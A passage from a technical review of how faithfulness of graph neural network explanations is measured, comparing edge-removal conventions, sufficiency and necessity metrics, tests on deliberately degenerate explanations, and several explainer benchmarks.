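All the scores that delete edges assume that everyone agrees on what deleting an edge means. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) separate two meanings:

- **Structural deletion** takes the edge out of the graph. The model recalculates everything that depends on the edges, such as how many neighbours a node has.
- **Message suppression** leaves the edge in the graph but sets the message it carries to zero. Everything else stays as it was.

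Suppose a node averages the messages 6, 3 and 9 from three neighbours, which gives 6, and an explanation marks the first two edges. Structural deletion leaves only one neighbour, so the average rises to 9. Message suppression sets the first two messages to zero but still divides by three, so the average falls to 3. The marked edges therefore seem to lower the model's output in the first test and raise it in the second.

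If the node adds the messages instead, both methods give 9. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two always agree if zero messages have no effect on the combined result and the weight of each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. A GIN that sums its messages meets both conditions. A GCN does not, because it scales messages by the number of neighbours, and neither does a graph attention network, because its weights must add up to one.

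To see how much this matters, the team built two versions of integrated gradients for edges, one based on each meaning, and scored both versions with both kinds of removal. They removed up to half the edges, in order of importance, and measured the average fall in the model's raw score for the predicted class. A larger fall counts as a better result. They trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and architecture. These are some of the results:

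| Dataset and model | Lead of the structural version under structural deletion | Lead of the suppression version under message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| BACE, attention network | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

In nine of the 11 combinations that used a GCN or an attention network, each version of the explainer scored better under its own kind of removal, so switching the kind of removal reversed their ranking. On the nine GIN combinations, the two kinds of removal gave the same scores to within 0.00001, as the proof implies.

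The effect is less consistent for GNNExplainer. When Di Mauro and colleagues held its rankings fixed, the kind of removal changed the score in seven of the 11 combinations, though not always in the same direction. When they built two versions of GNNExplainer, one for each kind of removal, each version did better than the other under its own kind in only four of the 11. These results are tentative because repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave very different rankings.

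The results also depend on which output the team measured and how they counted edges. For a GCN on BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's edges had more effect under message suppression when the team measured the raw score, but more effect under structural deletion when they measured the probability. An undirected edge can count as one item or as two, one for each direction. When the team counted it as one, each version of integrated gradients did best under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations.

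Some software sets an edge's weight to zero instead of deleting the edge. In GInX-Eval, Amara and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy only about a tenth as much as deletion did. In one of their architectures, the edge weight only adds a term to the message, so the neighbour's features still get through when the weight is zero.

Neither structural deletion nor message suppression avoids the out-of-distribution problem. Deletion can create impossible molecules, and suppression creates internal states that never occurred in training. *NICE* shows that masking messages shifts a GNN's internal representation even when the explanation is the known right answer. A mask of 0.5 turns a message of length 5 into one of length 2.5, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. The paper's remedy is to mix the message with random noise of the same length:

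new message = √ρ × message + √(1 − ρ) × noise

Here ρ is the share to preserve, from 0 to 1. The method keeps the average squared length of the messages the same, so a change in the prediction is more likely to come from lost information than from weaker messages. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged. But the model was not trained on random messages either, and its output now varies from run to run.

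Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that researchers report which kind of removal they used, without calling any one kind correct. The choice should depend on what the user wants to know. A fraud analyst needs structural deletion to find out whether a purchase would still look suspicious if it had never been linked to a certain payment token. Message suppression suits a developer who wants to know whether the model used the information that came through that link.

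## Testing the metrics on explanations known to be unfaithful

The kind of removal is only one of several choices behind a faithfulness score. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, wrote the common metrics as versions of one pair of formulas, which makes these choices easy to compare. They call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. Nobody can try every change, so a metric tries some of them and takes an average:

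Suf = average of D(output on the full graph, output after altering the rest of the graph)

Nec = average of D(output on the full graph, output after altering the explanation)

D is any measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the change in the predicted class's probability. A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. The team rescales these to exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec), so that higher is better for both, and uses the harmonic mean of the two as an overall score. If Suf is 0.2 and Nec is 0.7, the rescaled values are 0.82 and 0.50, and the overall score is 0.62.

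Fid−, Robust Fid− and GraphXAI's GEF all measure sufficiency in this sense, but they differ in how they calculate D and in which alterations they allow. The paper proves that for some models and graphs, a different set of alterations can shift the score by the whole range of D. The same explanation can then get the best possible score on one metric and the worst on another. A bank that has to certify its own explanations could choose the alterations that give them good scores, so Azzolin and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score without knowing its settings.

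The experiment supports this less strongly than the proof does. On a synthetic dataset, explanations from a model called LECI were more sufficient than those from GSAT (81 to 78 on a scale of 100) when the alterations included swapping in the rest of another graph. When the alterations only removed edges, GSAT led 84 to 82. The ranking changed, but these leads are about as large as the variation between training runs.

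When two metrics disagree, we can tell which one is wrong only if we already know whether the explanation is faithful. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested metrics on explanations known to be unfaithful.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

Their simplest dataset consists of graphs with up to 100 red and blue nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red, and negative otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither connected to any other node.

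Suppose the two parts of a self-explainable GNN, the extractor and the classifier, work like this:

- The extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "negative" if it receives the green node and "positive" if it receives the violet one.

This model is always right, and it explains each prediction with a single green or violet node. But that node cannot be the real basis of the prediction, because every graph contains both nodes, whatever its label. The model has to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, which it does in the extractor, and the explanation leaves this comparison out. The selected node only encodes the result, and the model would be equally accurate if green and violet were swapped.

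Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. They prove that a model that produces them can reach the lowest possible expected loss in five self-explainable designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. SMGNN's loss, for example, includes a penalty proportional to the share of nodes selected. In a graph with 30 red nodes, 20 blue ones and the two extra nodes, selecting all the red nodes incurs 30/52 of the full penalty, while selecting only the green node incurs 1/52. Both selections can lead to the right prediction, so selecting the green node gives a lower loss.

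The proof assumes all-or-nothing selection. It shows that degenerate solutions are among the best available, but not that training will find them. A second theorem extends the result to uninformative patterns of several nodes, if these are no larger than the genuine explanation.

### How many bad explanations each metric rejects

For the benchmark, the team used models trained to give explanations known to be unfaithful, and calculated a rejection ratio for each metric:

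rejection ratio = share of explanations for which at least one tested alteration changes the prediction

This version is for sufficiency metrics. A necessity metric rejects an explanation if at least one alteration to it leaves the prediction unchanged. For each metric, the team tried up to 50 alterations per explanation, and counted a nearly undecided output (a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 when there are two classes) as a changed prediction. Since all the explanations were bad, an ideal metric would reject them all.

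The other datasets were handwritten digits, film reviews and the Mutagenicity molecules (labelled MUTAG in the paper). The bad explanations for molecules marked carbon atoms for one class and hydrogen atoms for the other, although neither element distinguishes the classes. The table gives results for SMGNN on the colour dataset and GSAT on the molecules. Its last column comes from a separate check on the colour dataset, in which the explanations marked every node of the majority colour. These explanations contain all the evidence needed, so a good metric should reject almost none of them.

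| Metric | What it alters | Bad explanations rejected, colours | Bad explanations rejected, MUTAG | Sufficient explanations rejected, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes everything except the explanation | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Robust Fid− | Removes random edges outside it | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Suf | Swaps in the rest of another graph | 0% | 99% | 76% |
| Counterfactual fidelity | Changes the importance scores | 5% | 68% | 14% |
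| Fid+ | Removes the explanation | 20% | 5% | not tested |
| Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) | Removes random nodes and edges outside it | 48% | 94% | 1% |

A small graph shows why most metrics did so badly on the colours. Suppose it has three red nodes and two blue ones, so the ideal model described above predicts "negative" and gives the green node as its explanation.

- Fid− keeps only the green node. With no red or blue nodes left there is a tie, which counts as negative, so the prediction stays the same.
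- Robust Fid− removes edges, but the prediction depends only on nodes.
- Suf, as the team implemented it, swaps in the rest of another graph with the same label. That graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones too, so the prediction stays the same.
- Fid+ removes the green node. The classifier no longer receives anything it recognises and becomes undecided, so the green node appears to be necessary.

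The classifier does depend on the coded node, so necessity metrics cannot expose this kind of failure. Adding a sufficiency metric may not help, because the green node passes both Fid− and Fid+. With an ideal model, Fid− should reject the violet node, because the tie it leaves counts as negative. With the trained models, the rejection ratio was only 12 percent, with a standard deviation of 19 points between training runs.

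GSAT's explanations of the molecules were bad but did well on both tests. Removing the explanation changed the predicted probabilities by 0.79 on average, and keeping only the explanation changed them by just 0.13. Those averages give a characterization score of 0.83, higher than the 0.72 of the four-edge explanation in the earlier worked example.

### Why EST tests many supergraphs

A supergraph of an explanation is any graph that contains all of it. EST considers the supergraphs that lie within the original graph, and takes the largest change in the model's output:

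EST = max over supergraphs G′ of D(output on the full graph, output on G′)

The program samples supergraphs because there are usually far too many to test them all. For each sample, it keeps the explanation, keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, does the same for the remaining edges, and runs the model on the resulting graph.

In the graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, there are 32 ways to keep or drop the coloured nodes, and blue outnumbers red in six of them. A random supergraph therefore has a 19 percent chance of changing the prediction, and the chance that at least one of ten does so is 87 percent. Taking the maximum also matters, because an average over the same samples would be about 0.19, which looks like a mild defect. The metric also tests the explanation against many mixtures of missing nodes and edges, whereas a narrower metric tests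 it against only one kind of alteration.

If EST checked every supergraph, it could also distinguish between two models that share a minimal explanation. In the earlier triangle example, a single edge was an equally good minimal explanation for the rules "there is at least one edge" and "no node is isolated". Adding the third node without its edges changes only the second model's answer, so EST would reject the single edge only for that model. Azzolin and colleagues prove more generally that EST accepts a smallest label-preserving subgraph only if all its supergraphs within the original graph also preserve the label.

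Because EST relies on random sampling, it can miss degenerate explanations. For example, if a graph has 90 red nodes and ten blue ones, a random half of the nodes will almost never contain more blue than red, so EST will probably miss a degenerate explanation there. This may be why it rejected only about half of the bad explanations on the colour dataset. For GSAT, more samples raised EST's rejection ratio to about 65 percent, while the other metrics gained little or levelled off at about 17 percent.

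Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, EST had the highest rejection ratio in seven and was within five points of the highest in the rest. Suf had a higher ratio than EST for all three models on the molecules, at 99 percent against 94 to 97 percent. But in separate checks on colours and digits, Suf rejected 35 to 93 percent of the sufficient explanations, while EST rejected 1 to 7 percent. A metric that rejects nearly everything will do well on a benchmark of bad explanations, so metrics need to be tested on sufficient explanations too.

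Some of Suf's rejections are justified, because it applies a stricter standard than EST. Three red nodes guarantee the answer "negative" in their own graph, which has only two blue nodes. If Suf puts them next to 40 blue nodes from another graph, the right answer changes. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two standards. An explanation is sufficient in the strict sense if every graph that contains it gets the same prediction. It has only "deletion sufficiency", which EST tests, if deleting other parts of the original graph never changes the prediction.

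On many tasks, some graphs cannot have a strictly sufficient explanation. If a mutagenic molecule is a subgraph of a harmless one, even the whole mutagenic molecule does not guarantee its label. Weinbauer and colleagues found such pairs in nine of the ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text they checked. In the small MUTAG dataset, 14 percent of the molecules were subgraphs of a molecule with the other label. In Mutagenicity, the larger dataset that Azzolin and colleagues used, only 0.3 percent were. On the colour task, adding enough nodes of the other colour changes any graph's label, so a poor score by the strict standard may reflect the task rather than the explanation.

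### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models in the ordinary way, without telling them what to give as explanations. They chose settings that encouraged small ones. These are some of the results, with a description of what the explanations marked in example runs:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | What the explanations marked |
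|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, DIR | 98% | 70% | 28% | The violet node for negative graphs, usually one blue node for positive ones |
| Colours, GSAT | 100% | 59% | 12% | Usually one red or one blue node |
| Digits, SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% | 69% | Background pixels |
| Digits, GSAT | 95% | 2% | 1% | The digit and some background |
| Reviews, DIR | 83% | 50% | 38% | Punctuation for negative reviews, often common words for positive ones |
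| Reviews, SMGNN | 83% | 4% | 2% | Emotional words |

Degenerate explanations can therefore appear unintentionally. In the example run of DIR on colours, EST rejected 47 percent of the explanations and Fid− rejected none. GSAT's explanations on the same dataset are easier to mistake for good ones, because red and blue are the colours that matter. But one red node does not show that the model compares the totals of red and blue nodes. In the example run, Fid− accepted 99 percent of these explanations.

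The team had pushed some models hard towards small explanations. For example, it limited DIR to 1 percent of the nodes on the colour dataset, compared with 50 percent in its other experiments. The results show that degenerate explanations can arise in ordinary training, but not how common they are at typical settings. The results on molecules are also harder to interpret, because nobody knows what those models based their predictions on. EST rejected 65 percent of GSAT's explanations and 75 percent of SMGNN's, but some of these rejections may be false alarms.

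### False alarms and padded explanations

EST can reject a faithful explanation if the model handles unfamiliar graphs badly. For example, the house detector from the discussion of out-of-distribution graphs recognises a house only if the graph has more than ten edges. Suppose a graph has the six edges of a house and 20 others, none of which touches the house. EST's sampling keeps one of these other edges only if it keeps both nodes and then the edge itself, which has a probability of one in eight. Usually two or three of them remain, so the sampled graph has eight or nine edges and the model outputs "no house". EST would therefore reject the correct explanation, although Robust Fid− would accept it.

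Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms to catch more deceptive explanations. That makes sense for an auditor, but less for someone choosing between explainers. EST had a low false-alarm rate of 1 to 7 percent on large explanations in two tasks with known solutions, so I expect more false alarms with small motifs in molecules.

Conversely, EST cannot detect irrelevant additions. Every supergraph of the larger explanation is also a supergraph of the smaller one, so adding to an explanation can only remove tests it might have failed. The whole graph has no supergraph but itself, so it always passes. In ordinary training on the film reviews, GSAT gave nearly every word a score close to 1. Its explanations were therefore whole reviews, and EST, Fid− and Robust Fid− rejected none of them.

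Tiny explanations can also pass deletion tests without explaining the prediction. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that deleting parts of a graph without cycles never creates a cycle. If a model correctly predicts "no cycles", any single node therefore passes every deletion test.

The necessity metric Fid+ does not penalise explanations padded with irrelevant edges. In their 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues prove that Robust Fid+ does not either, because it removes each edge with the same probability, however many edges the explanation contains. They propose removing a fixed number of edges instead, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If only one edge matters and the metric removes two at random, it has a 50 percent chance of removing that edge from an explanation with four edges, but only a 10 percent chance from an explanation with 20.

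In a test on GSAT, enlarging the explanations from the top 30 percent of the graph to the top 90 percent lowered the new necessity score from 54 to 34 but raised Robust Fid+ slightly, from 18 to 21. The new score could therefore complement EST but not replace it, because a coded node would still look necessary.

Self-explainable GNNs allow another check on padding, which is to run the model again on its own explanation. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, the edges whose scores change on the second run are mostly ones outside the known right answer. The paper lowers their scores accordingly:

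new score = first score × (1 − η × change in score), or 0 if the result is negative

Here η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.5 on the second run gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and ranks below an edge that scored 0.8 both times. This may remove irrelevant edges from an otherwise good explanation, but it would not expose the green node, because the ideal colour model would select that node again if given only that node.

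For some models, an explanation has to include padding to be strictly faithful. The 2025 paper considers ordinary GNNs that are injective, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. Any change to the graph then alters the output at least slightly, so the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole-graph prediction is the whole graph. To be useful, an explanation of such a model has to allow for small changes in the output.

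### Plausible explanations that leave out what the model used

Degenerate explanations often look odd, and a reader may become suspicious when a model explains a film review's sentiment with a comma. In a 2026 study, Azzolin and colleagues tested whether unfaithful explanations can also look right. They added coloured patches to the digit images. Each colour corresponded to one digit, so a model could use the patches, the digit or both. The explanations they tested marked the digit and the pixels next to it, and matched the expected answer with an F1 of 0.99.

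The models also relied on the patches. Giving the patches the colours of another digit reduced SMGNN's accuracy from 100 percent to 0.1 percent and GSAT's from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. Blacking out the digit instead reduced accuracy to about 9 percent, roughly chance for ten digits. Both models needed the digit and the patches, but the explanations showed only the digit. If the patches had stood for a protected attribute such as ethnicity, the explanations would have hidden its use.

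Robust Fid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16 percent of GSAT's. EST rejected 51 percent of SMGNN's and 54 percent of GSAT's, and Fid− did nearly as well. All three metrics therefore accepted a large share of explanations that left out something crucial.

A high plausibility score therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, whether it is measured against a planted motif or human rationales, though a low score can be a sign of unfaithfulness. When the models were trained normally on the digits without patches, GSAT's explanations had an AUROC of 0.83 against the digit and EST rejected few of them, while SMGNN's had an AUROC of 0.43 and EST rejected nearly all.

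The same gap matters for models meant to work on new kinds of data. Researchers often train such a model to extract the part of the graph that determines the label in all kinds of data, then check how well it found that part. The 2025 paper proves that even if the model extracts exactly the right motif, its prediction can still change with the rest of the graph unless the motif is also strictly sufficient for the model.

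## One set of metrics across many tasks

Explanations used in a working system need to be more than faithful. A bank's fraud team, for example, also needs them to be short enough to read, ready within seconds and identical when an auditor requests them again. In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues, a team largely from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, published a benchmark that measures all of these qualities without a ground truth.

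The benchmark covers eight explainers and ten tasks from five graphs: Cora, BA-Shapes, a network of GitHub developers, films linked by shared viewers, and a random graph with invented labels. Each graph has one task about its nodes and one about its edges. The tasks are classification for the first three graphs and regression for the other two, where the model predicts a number, such as a film's average rating. The team trained two kinds of GNN for each task and explained 100 predictions of each, which makes 16,000 explainer-prediction pairs. The total of about 2 million explanations is much higher, presumably because one of the scores requires running each explainer many times on the same input.

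### Four scores without a ground truth

Effective compactness is the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, so lower is better. The program removes edges one at a time, starting with the explainer's highest-ranked edge, until the predicted class changes or, in regression, the output crosses a threshold. It stops counting at 100 because Nerini and colleagues think nobody could meaningfully inspect a longer explanation. For features, the program replaces values with those of a reference node or edge, which is the most typical member of another class.

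The program also stops when no edges are left to remove. Suppose a node has eight edges in the neighbourhood the model uses, but the prediction depends only on the node's own features. Its effective compactness is 8, the same as if the eighth removal had changed the prediction. This doesn't favour any explainer, since they all get 8, but it makes averages on sparse graphs look better than they should.

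Pertinence measures how often removal in the explainer's order lowers the model's output more than removal in a random order:

pertinence = steps at which the explainer's order gives the lower output / all steps

Suppose a model with two classes gives its prediction a probability of 0.90 on the full graph, and the prediction changes after four removals in the explainer's order:

| Edges removed | Probability, explainer's order | Probability, random order | Explainer's order lower? |
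|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | No (tie) |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |

Pertinence is 3/4. The program repeats the comparison with 30 to 100 random orders and averages the results. Comparing with random removal partly protects against the out-of-distribution problem, because both orders damage the same graph. But an explainer whose order happened to produce stranger graphs than random removal would still get credit for the resulting disruption to the model's predictions.

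Ties count against the explainer, so a pertinence score below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that it did worse than random. If a ranking is no better than random and 20 percent of the steps are ties, each order leads at 40 percent and pertinence is 0.40. Ties are common when a task has few features or when many features are relevant. Counting each tie as half a win would give the random ranking a score of 0.5.

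Feature pertinence can also be low when the other class consists of two very different groups and the reference node belongs to the group that is less like the node being explained. Copying the reference node's features one by one may then change the output erratically, and a random order can do almost as well as a good one. Nerini and colleagues explain both problems, yet they advise practitioners to reject any explanation that scores below 0.5.

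The third score is repeatability, which the benchmark calls stability. It compares the importance scores from two runs on the same input, after scaling each set of scores to length 1:

repeatability = 1 − (distance between the two scaled sets) / 2

Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a repeatability of about 0.65, although according to the guidelines, 0 means completely random explanations. Repeatability can be 0 only if one run reverses the sign of every score in the other. High values can also mislead. If three edges score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in one run and 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 in the next, repeatability is 0.98, but a reader who sees only the top edge gets a different explanation each time.

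The last score is the time needed to produce an explanation.

### Input×Gradient and GNNExplainer

These are the results for node classification, averaged over three graphs and two kinds of GNN:

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Changes needed, features | Changes needed, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25 | 38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 26 | 37 |
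| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32 | 43 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 36 | 43 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50 | 42 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 67 | 40 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 68 | 40 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 83 | 61 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, which takes about 0.01 seconds. Its pertinence was at least 0.78 on all four types of task, for both features and edges. Integrated gradients did about as well but took up to 1.3 seconds, so Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default.

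GNNExplainer scored 0.90 on features but 0.54 on edges, so a single combined score would have hidden its weakness on edges. Nerini and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of access to the model's internals. That is doubtful, because GNNExplainer also uses gradients to learn its edge weights. More likely, the reason is that GNNExplainer is trained to find edges that preserve the prediction when kept, whereas pertinence is higher when removing the chosen edges lowers the output. If a graph contains redundant evidence, the chosen edges can be enough to preserve the prediction even though removing them barely changes the output.

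Effective compactness distinguishes the explainers less well on edges. By pertinence, GNNExplainer ranked edges barely better than random, yet it needed only about six more removals than the best explainer. The averages can also combine very different cases. In edge regression, most explainers needed an average of about 49 feature changes, with a standard deviation of about 54. Values between 0 and 100 can vary that much only if most are near one end or the other, so the prediction probably changed almost at once in some settings and hardly ever in others.

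The benchmark's plots show no trade-off between pertinence and effective compactness. This result adds limited information because both scores come from the same sequence of changes, so an explainer that puts the most damaging edges first will tend to do well on both.

### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the ten tasks requires a prediction about a whole graph, so the results don't cover tasks such as classifying molecules. Nerini and colleagues also included only explainers that had an open-source licence, could score both features and edges, and could handle every type of task in the benchmark. This excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, among others. The winner is therefore the best of eight methods that met a company's requirements, and six of those eight send signals backwards through the model.

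Some of the models were also weak. The two that predicted whether one GitHub developer follows another were right only 60 and 62 percent of the time. Nerini and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the metrics test whether an explanation fits the model, not whether the model is right. That is a fair defence of the scores, but the ranking may differ for models accurate enough to deploy.

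The company's software is proprietary, and other researchers can only ask for selected pieces of code. They can reimplement the metrics from the published pseudocode but cannot easily check the reported numbers.

The guidelines recommend a pertinence of at least 0.6 and a repeatability of at least 0.8. Nerini and colleagues expect repeatability to be similar on new data because it depends mostly on the explainer's algorithm. They advise measuring pertinence and effective compactness again, on 50 to 100 predictions at first and on at least 200 before deployment, because these two metrics also depend on the data.

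The compactness threshold is harder to meet on some datasets than on others. In node tasks, an explainer should change no more than 10 percent of the features. Cora has 1,433 features, so the limit is 143, and every explainer passes because the count of changes stops at 100. The random graph has 16 features, so an explainer passes only if a single change is enough.

### Comparing different models

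All the scores so far compare explainers on the same model. Someone choosing between models may want to know which has better explanations, but a fall in probability is a poor measure of that. Suppose removing the explanation lowers one model's probability for its predicted class from 0.99 to 0.60, and another's from 0.60 to 0.45. The first model has the larger fall, but if there are two classes, only the second model's prediction changes.

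AIM, the framework of Proszewska and Siddharth, therefore counts changes in the predicted class and ignores changes in probability. Its name stands for accuracy, instance level and model level. It has ten metrics:

| Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Agreement with known motifs, for explanations of single predictions (A1) and for patterns the model has learned (A2) |
| I1 | How often the class stays the same when the graph keeps the explanation and a random half of the other nodes |
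| I2 | How often the class changes when the graph loses the explanation and a random half of the other nodes |
| I3, I4 | Stability when about 10 percent of the node features or edges outside the explanation change |
| I5 | Repeatability |
| M1, M2 | How much the explanations change after random changes to the learned patterns |
| M3 | How little the learned patterns duplicate each other |

Certain self-explainable GNNs predict from the input's similarity to learned patterns, which are small graphs or prototypes. People can inspect these patterns to see what the model detects in general. But when Proszewska and Siddharth altered the patterns at random, the explanations of single predictions changed little. They suspect that the models use the patterns less effectively than intended. The explainer could also be the cause, since M1 and M2 measure only its output. Checking whether the model's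 predictions also change would help identify the cause.

AIM is meant to show where a model's explanations are weak, so it has no overall score. For example, the prototype network ProtGNN did better on sufficiency and necessity than the networks that learn small graphs, but its explanations were less stable. Proszewska and Siddharth used such results to design a new model, XGKN. On BA-2Motifs, the overlap between XGKN's explanations and the planted motif was 0.50, compared with 0.33 for KerGNN, the model they set out to improve.

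A comparison of models still depends on the explainer used with each one. On BA-2Motifs, the overlap for a GIN was 0.25 with GNNExplainer and 0.50 with integrated gradients, a larger gap than between KerGNN and XGKN. On MUTAG, ProtGNN scored 0.65 in the main comparison, the lowest of the models tested. It had scored 0.76 with GNNExplainer, but Proszewska and Siddharth chose a different explainer for it, which did better on BA-2Motifs. AIM therefore evaluates model-explainer pairs.

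AIM also leaves out sparsity because a short explanation may omit something important. This is a reasonable objection to rewarding brevity for its own sake, but nothing else in the framework directly penalises irrelevant nodes when there is no known answer. In that case, Proszewska and Siddharth choose the cut-off that maximises the sum of sufficiency and necessity, and an explanation padded with irrelevant nodes can score well on both.

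### The same explainer on different architectures

Longa and colleagues had already asked which GNNs are easiest to explain, using ten explainers, eight architectures and six datasets. The answer depended on the task and the metric. In graph classification, GIN was the hardest to explain by both plausibility and fidelity. In node classification, GIN had the best fidelity, while GraphSAGE had the most plausible explanations but the worst fidelity.

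GNNExplainer had the best average on both metrics in Longa and colleagues' node classification tests, although its edge rankings were close to random in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark. These results are compatible because Longa and colleagues measured fidelity for nodes only by keeping the explanation, which they acknowledge favours large explanations, while Nerini and colleagues removed edges.

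Their overall ranking also uses only the best-explained class for each combination of dataset, model and explainer, so it leaves out a problem that appears in their detailed results. In Grid-House, positive graphs contain both motifs and negative graphs contain only one. Explanations with high plausibility had high fidelity for positive graphs but low fidelity for negative graphs, probably because the models predicted "negative" by default.

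In another dataset, the task is to count star-shaped motifs. Longa and colleagues gave the trained models only the stars, which were supposed to be the right explanation. Every model predicted "three or four stars", even when there was only one. Since the models were accurate on whole graphs, they must have needed something from the rest of the graph to count correctly, so an explainer that marked only the stars would have had poor fidelity on the other two classes.

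Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, measured directly how much explanations change with the architecture. They took the top ten edges for a graph convolutional network (GCN) and calculated the Jaccard index with the top ten for three other architectures. They also ran each explainer on the same GCN with different random seeds. The two measurements are most useful side by side:

| Explainer and dataset | Overlap between seeds, same GCN | Overlap between GCN and other architectures |
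|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, IMDB-B | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 |
| GNNExplainer, Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| RCExplainer, IMDB-B | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |
| RCExplainer, Proteins | 0.85–0.91 | 0.37–0.42 |
| RCExplainer, AIDS | 0.95–0.97 | 0.81–0.85 |

GNNExplainer's explanations differed about as much between two runs on one model as between two architectures, so their low overlap across architectures is little evidence of a difference between the architectures. RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction even if the graph is slightly altered, gave much more consistent explanations across runs, but they did change with the architecture.

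Kosan and colleagues treat this change as instability. But if two models rely on different evidence, a faithful explainer should explain them differently. An explainer that ignored the model would get a perfect score of 1.0.

Small graphs also account for part of the high scores on AIDS. The AIDS molecules have about 16 edges on average, so two random choices of ten edges would overlap by about 0.45. The IMDB-B networks have about 97 edges on average, so two random choices of ten edges would overlap by only about 0.05.

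GNNExplainer's repeatability also differs between the two benchmarks, from at least 0.96 in Nerini's to as low as 0.18 in this one. The benchmarks use different datasets and different formulas. Small changes in the scores barely affect the distance between two lists of scores, but they can replace most of the top ten edges. The overlap between the top tens is the better measure for someone who will see only those edges.

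Despite these changes, GNNExplainer's explanations preserved the prediction almost equally often in each run. Kosan and colleagues conclude that many predictions have several equally good explanations. They found no explainer that was best on every dataset. RCExplainer did very well on MUTAG but poorly on IMDB-B and on the film reviews of Graph-SST2.

Some explainers suggest changes to a molecule that would alter the prediction. Unlike most other benchmarks, the one by Kosan and colleagues also checks whether the changed molecule is still in one piece, as real molecules nearly always are. The suggested changes often failed this check. An edit that splits a molecule in two could score well on effective compactness, although a chemist could not use it.

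### The objection to task-agnostic explanation

Chaszczewicz doubts that any explainer can be reliable for every purpose. She uses "task" to mean what a person wants to do with an explanation, such as finding a bug or deciding whether to block a payment. An explainer could be faithful by every metric and still not help with either task.

As part of her argument, she describes the same three stages in research on images, text and graphs. Researchers first present a method in a simple setting. Others then find that it fails basic tests. Finally, new metrics and benchmarks give conflicting results, and nobody can say which method to use for a given purpose. For GNNs, her examples include the conflicting rankings from *GraphFramEx* and Yuan's benchmark. *GraphFramEx* included a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but the best method on a new dataset was not among the tree's recommendations.

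Conflicting benchmarks alone don't prove that no general method exists, because the studies used different models, graphs and scores. Chaszczewicz cites stronger evidence, a 2022 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues. It covers explainers, such as integrated gradients, that satisfy two common mathematical conditions, and shows that their users cannot, in general, do better than guessing at tasks such as identifying a feature that the model wrongly relies on. Integrated gradients may still work for a particular model, but its high pertinence in Nerini's benchmark doesn't guarantee that it can help someone find such a feature.

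Chaszczewicz recommends either proving guarantees that matter for a specific use or testing explanations in that use. Such tests can also give unclear answers. She describes two studies of credit card fraud that used the same group of experts. Explanations improved the results in one study but made no significant difference in the other, which had a slightly different set-up.

Nerini's benchmark only partly answers this objection. Its results may not transfer, so its guidelines include measuring pertinence again on the user's own data. The procedure is still general, and it can rule out an explainer whose edge order is no better than random before anyone pays for a study with fraud analysts. But none of the benchmark's four scores measures whether those analysts make better decisions.

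### Letting users weight the metrics

If different uses call for different properties, a single ranking has to favour some users over others. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, let the user decide. Their explainer searches for the connected subgraph with the highest weighted sum:

score = w₁ × fidelity + w₂ × interpretability + w₃ × stability

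Fidelity is the characterization score. Interpretability measures how well the subgraph matches a user-supplied library of familiar motifs, with more credit for motifs typical of the predicted class. This score therefore depends on the library, and the team did not test it on readers.

Suppose explanation A has a fidelity of 0.8 and an interpretability of 0.4, B has 0.6 and 0.7, and stability has no weight. If fidelity has a weight of 0.7 and interpretability 0.3, A scores higher, at 0.68 to B's 0.63. If the weights are equal, B scores higher, at 0.65 to A's 0.60. Only the weights have changed, so a ranking that reported totals from just one weighting would not show that the order depends on them.

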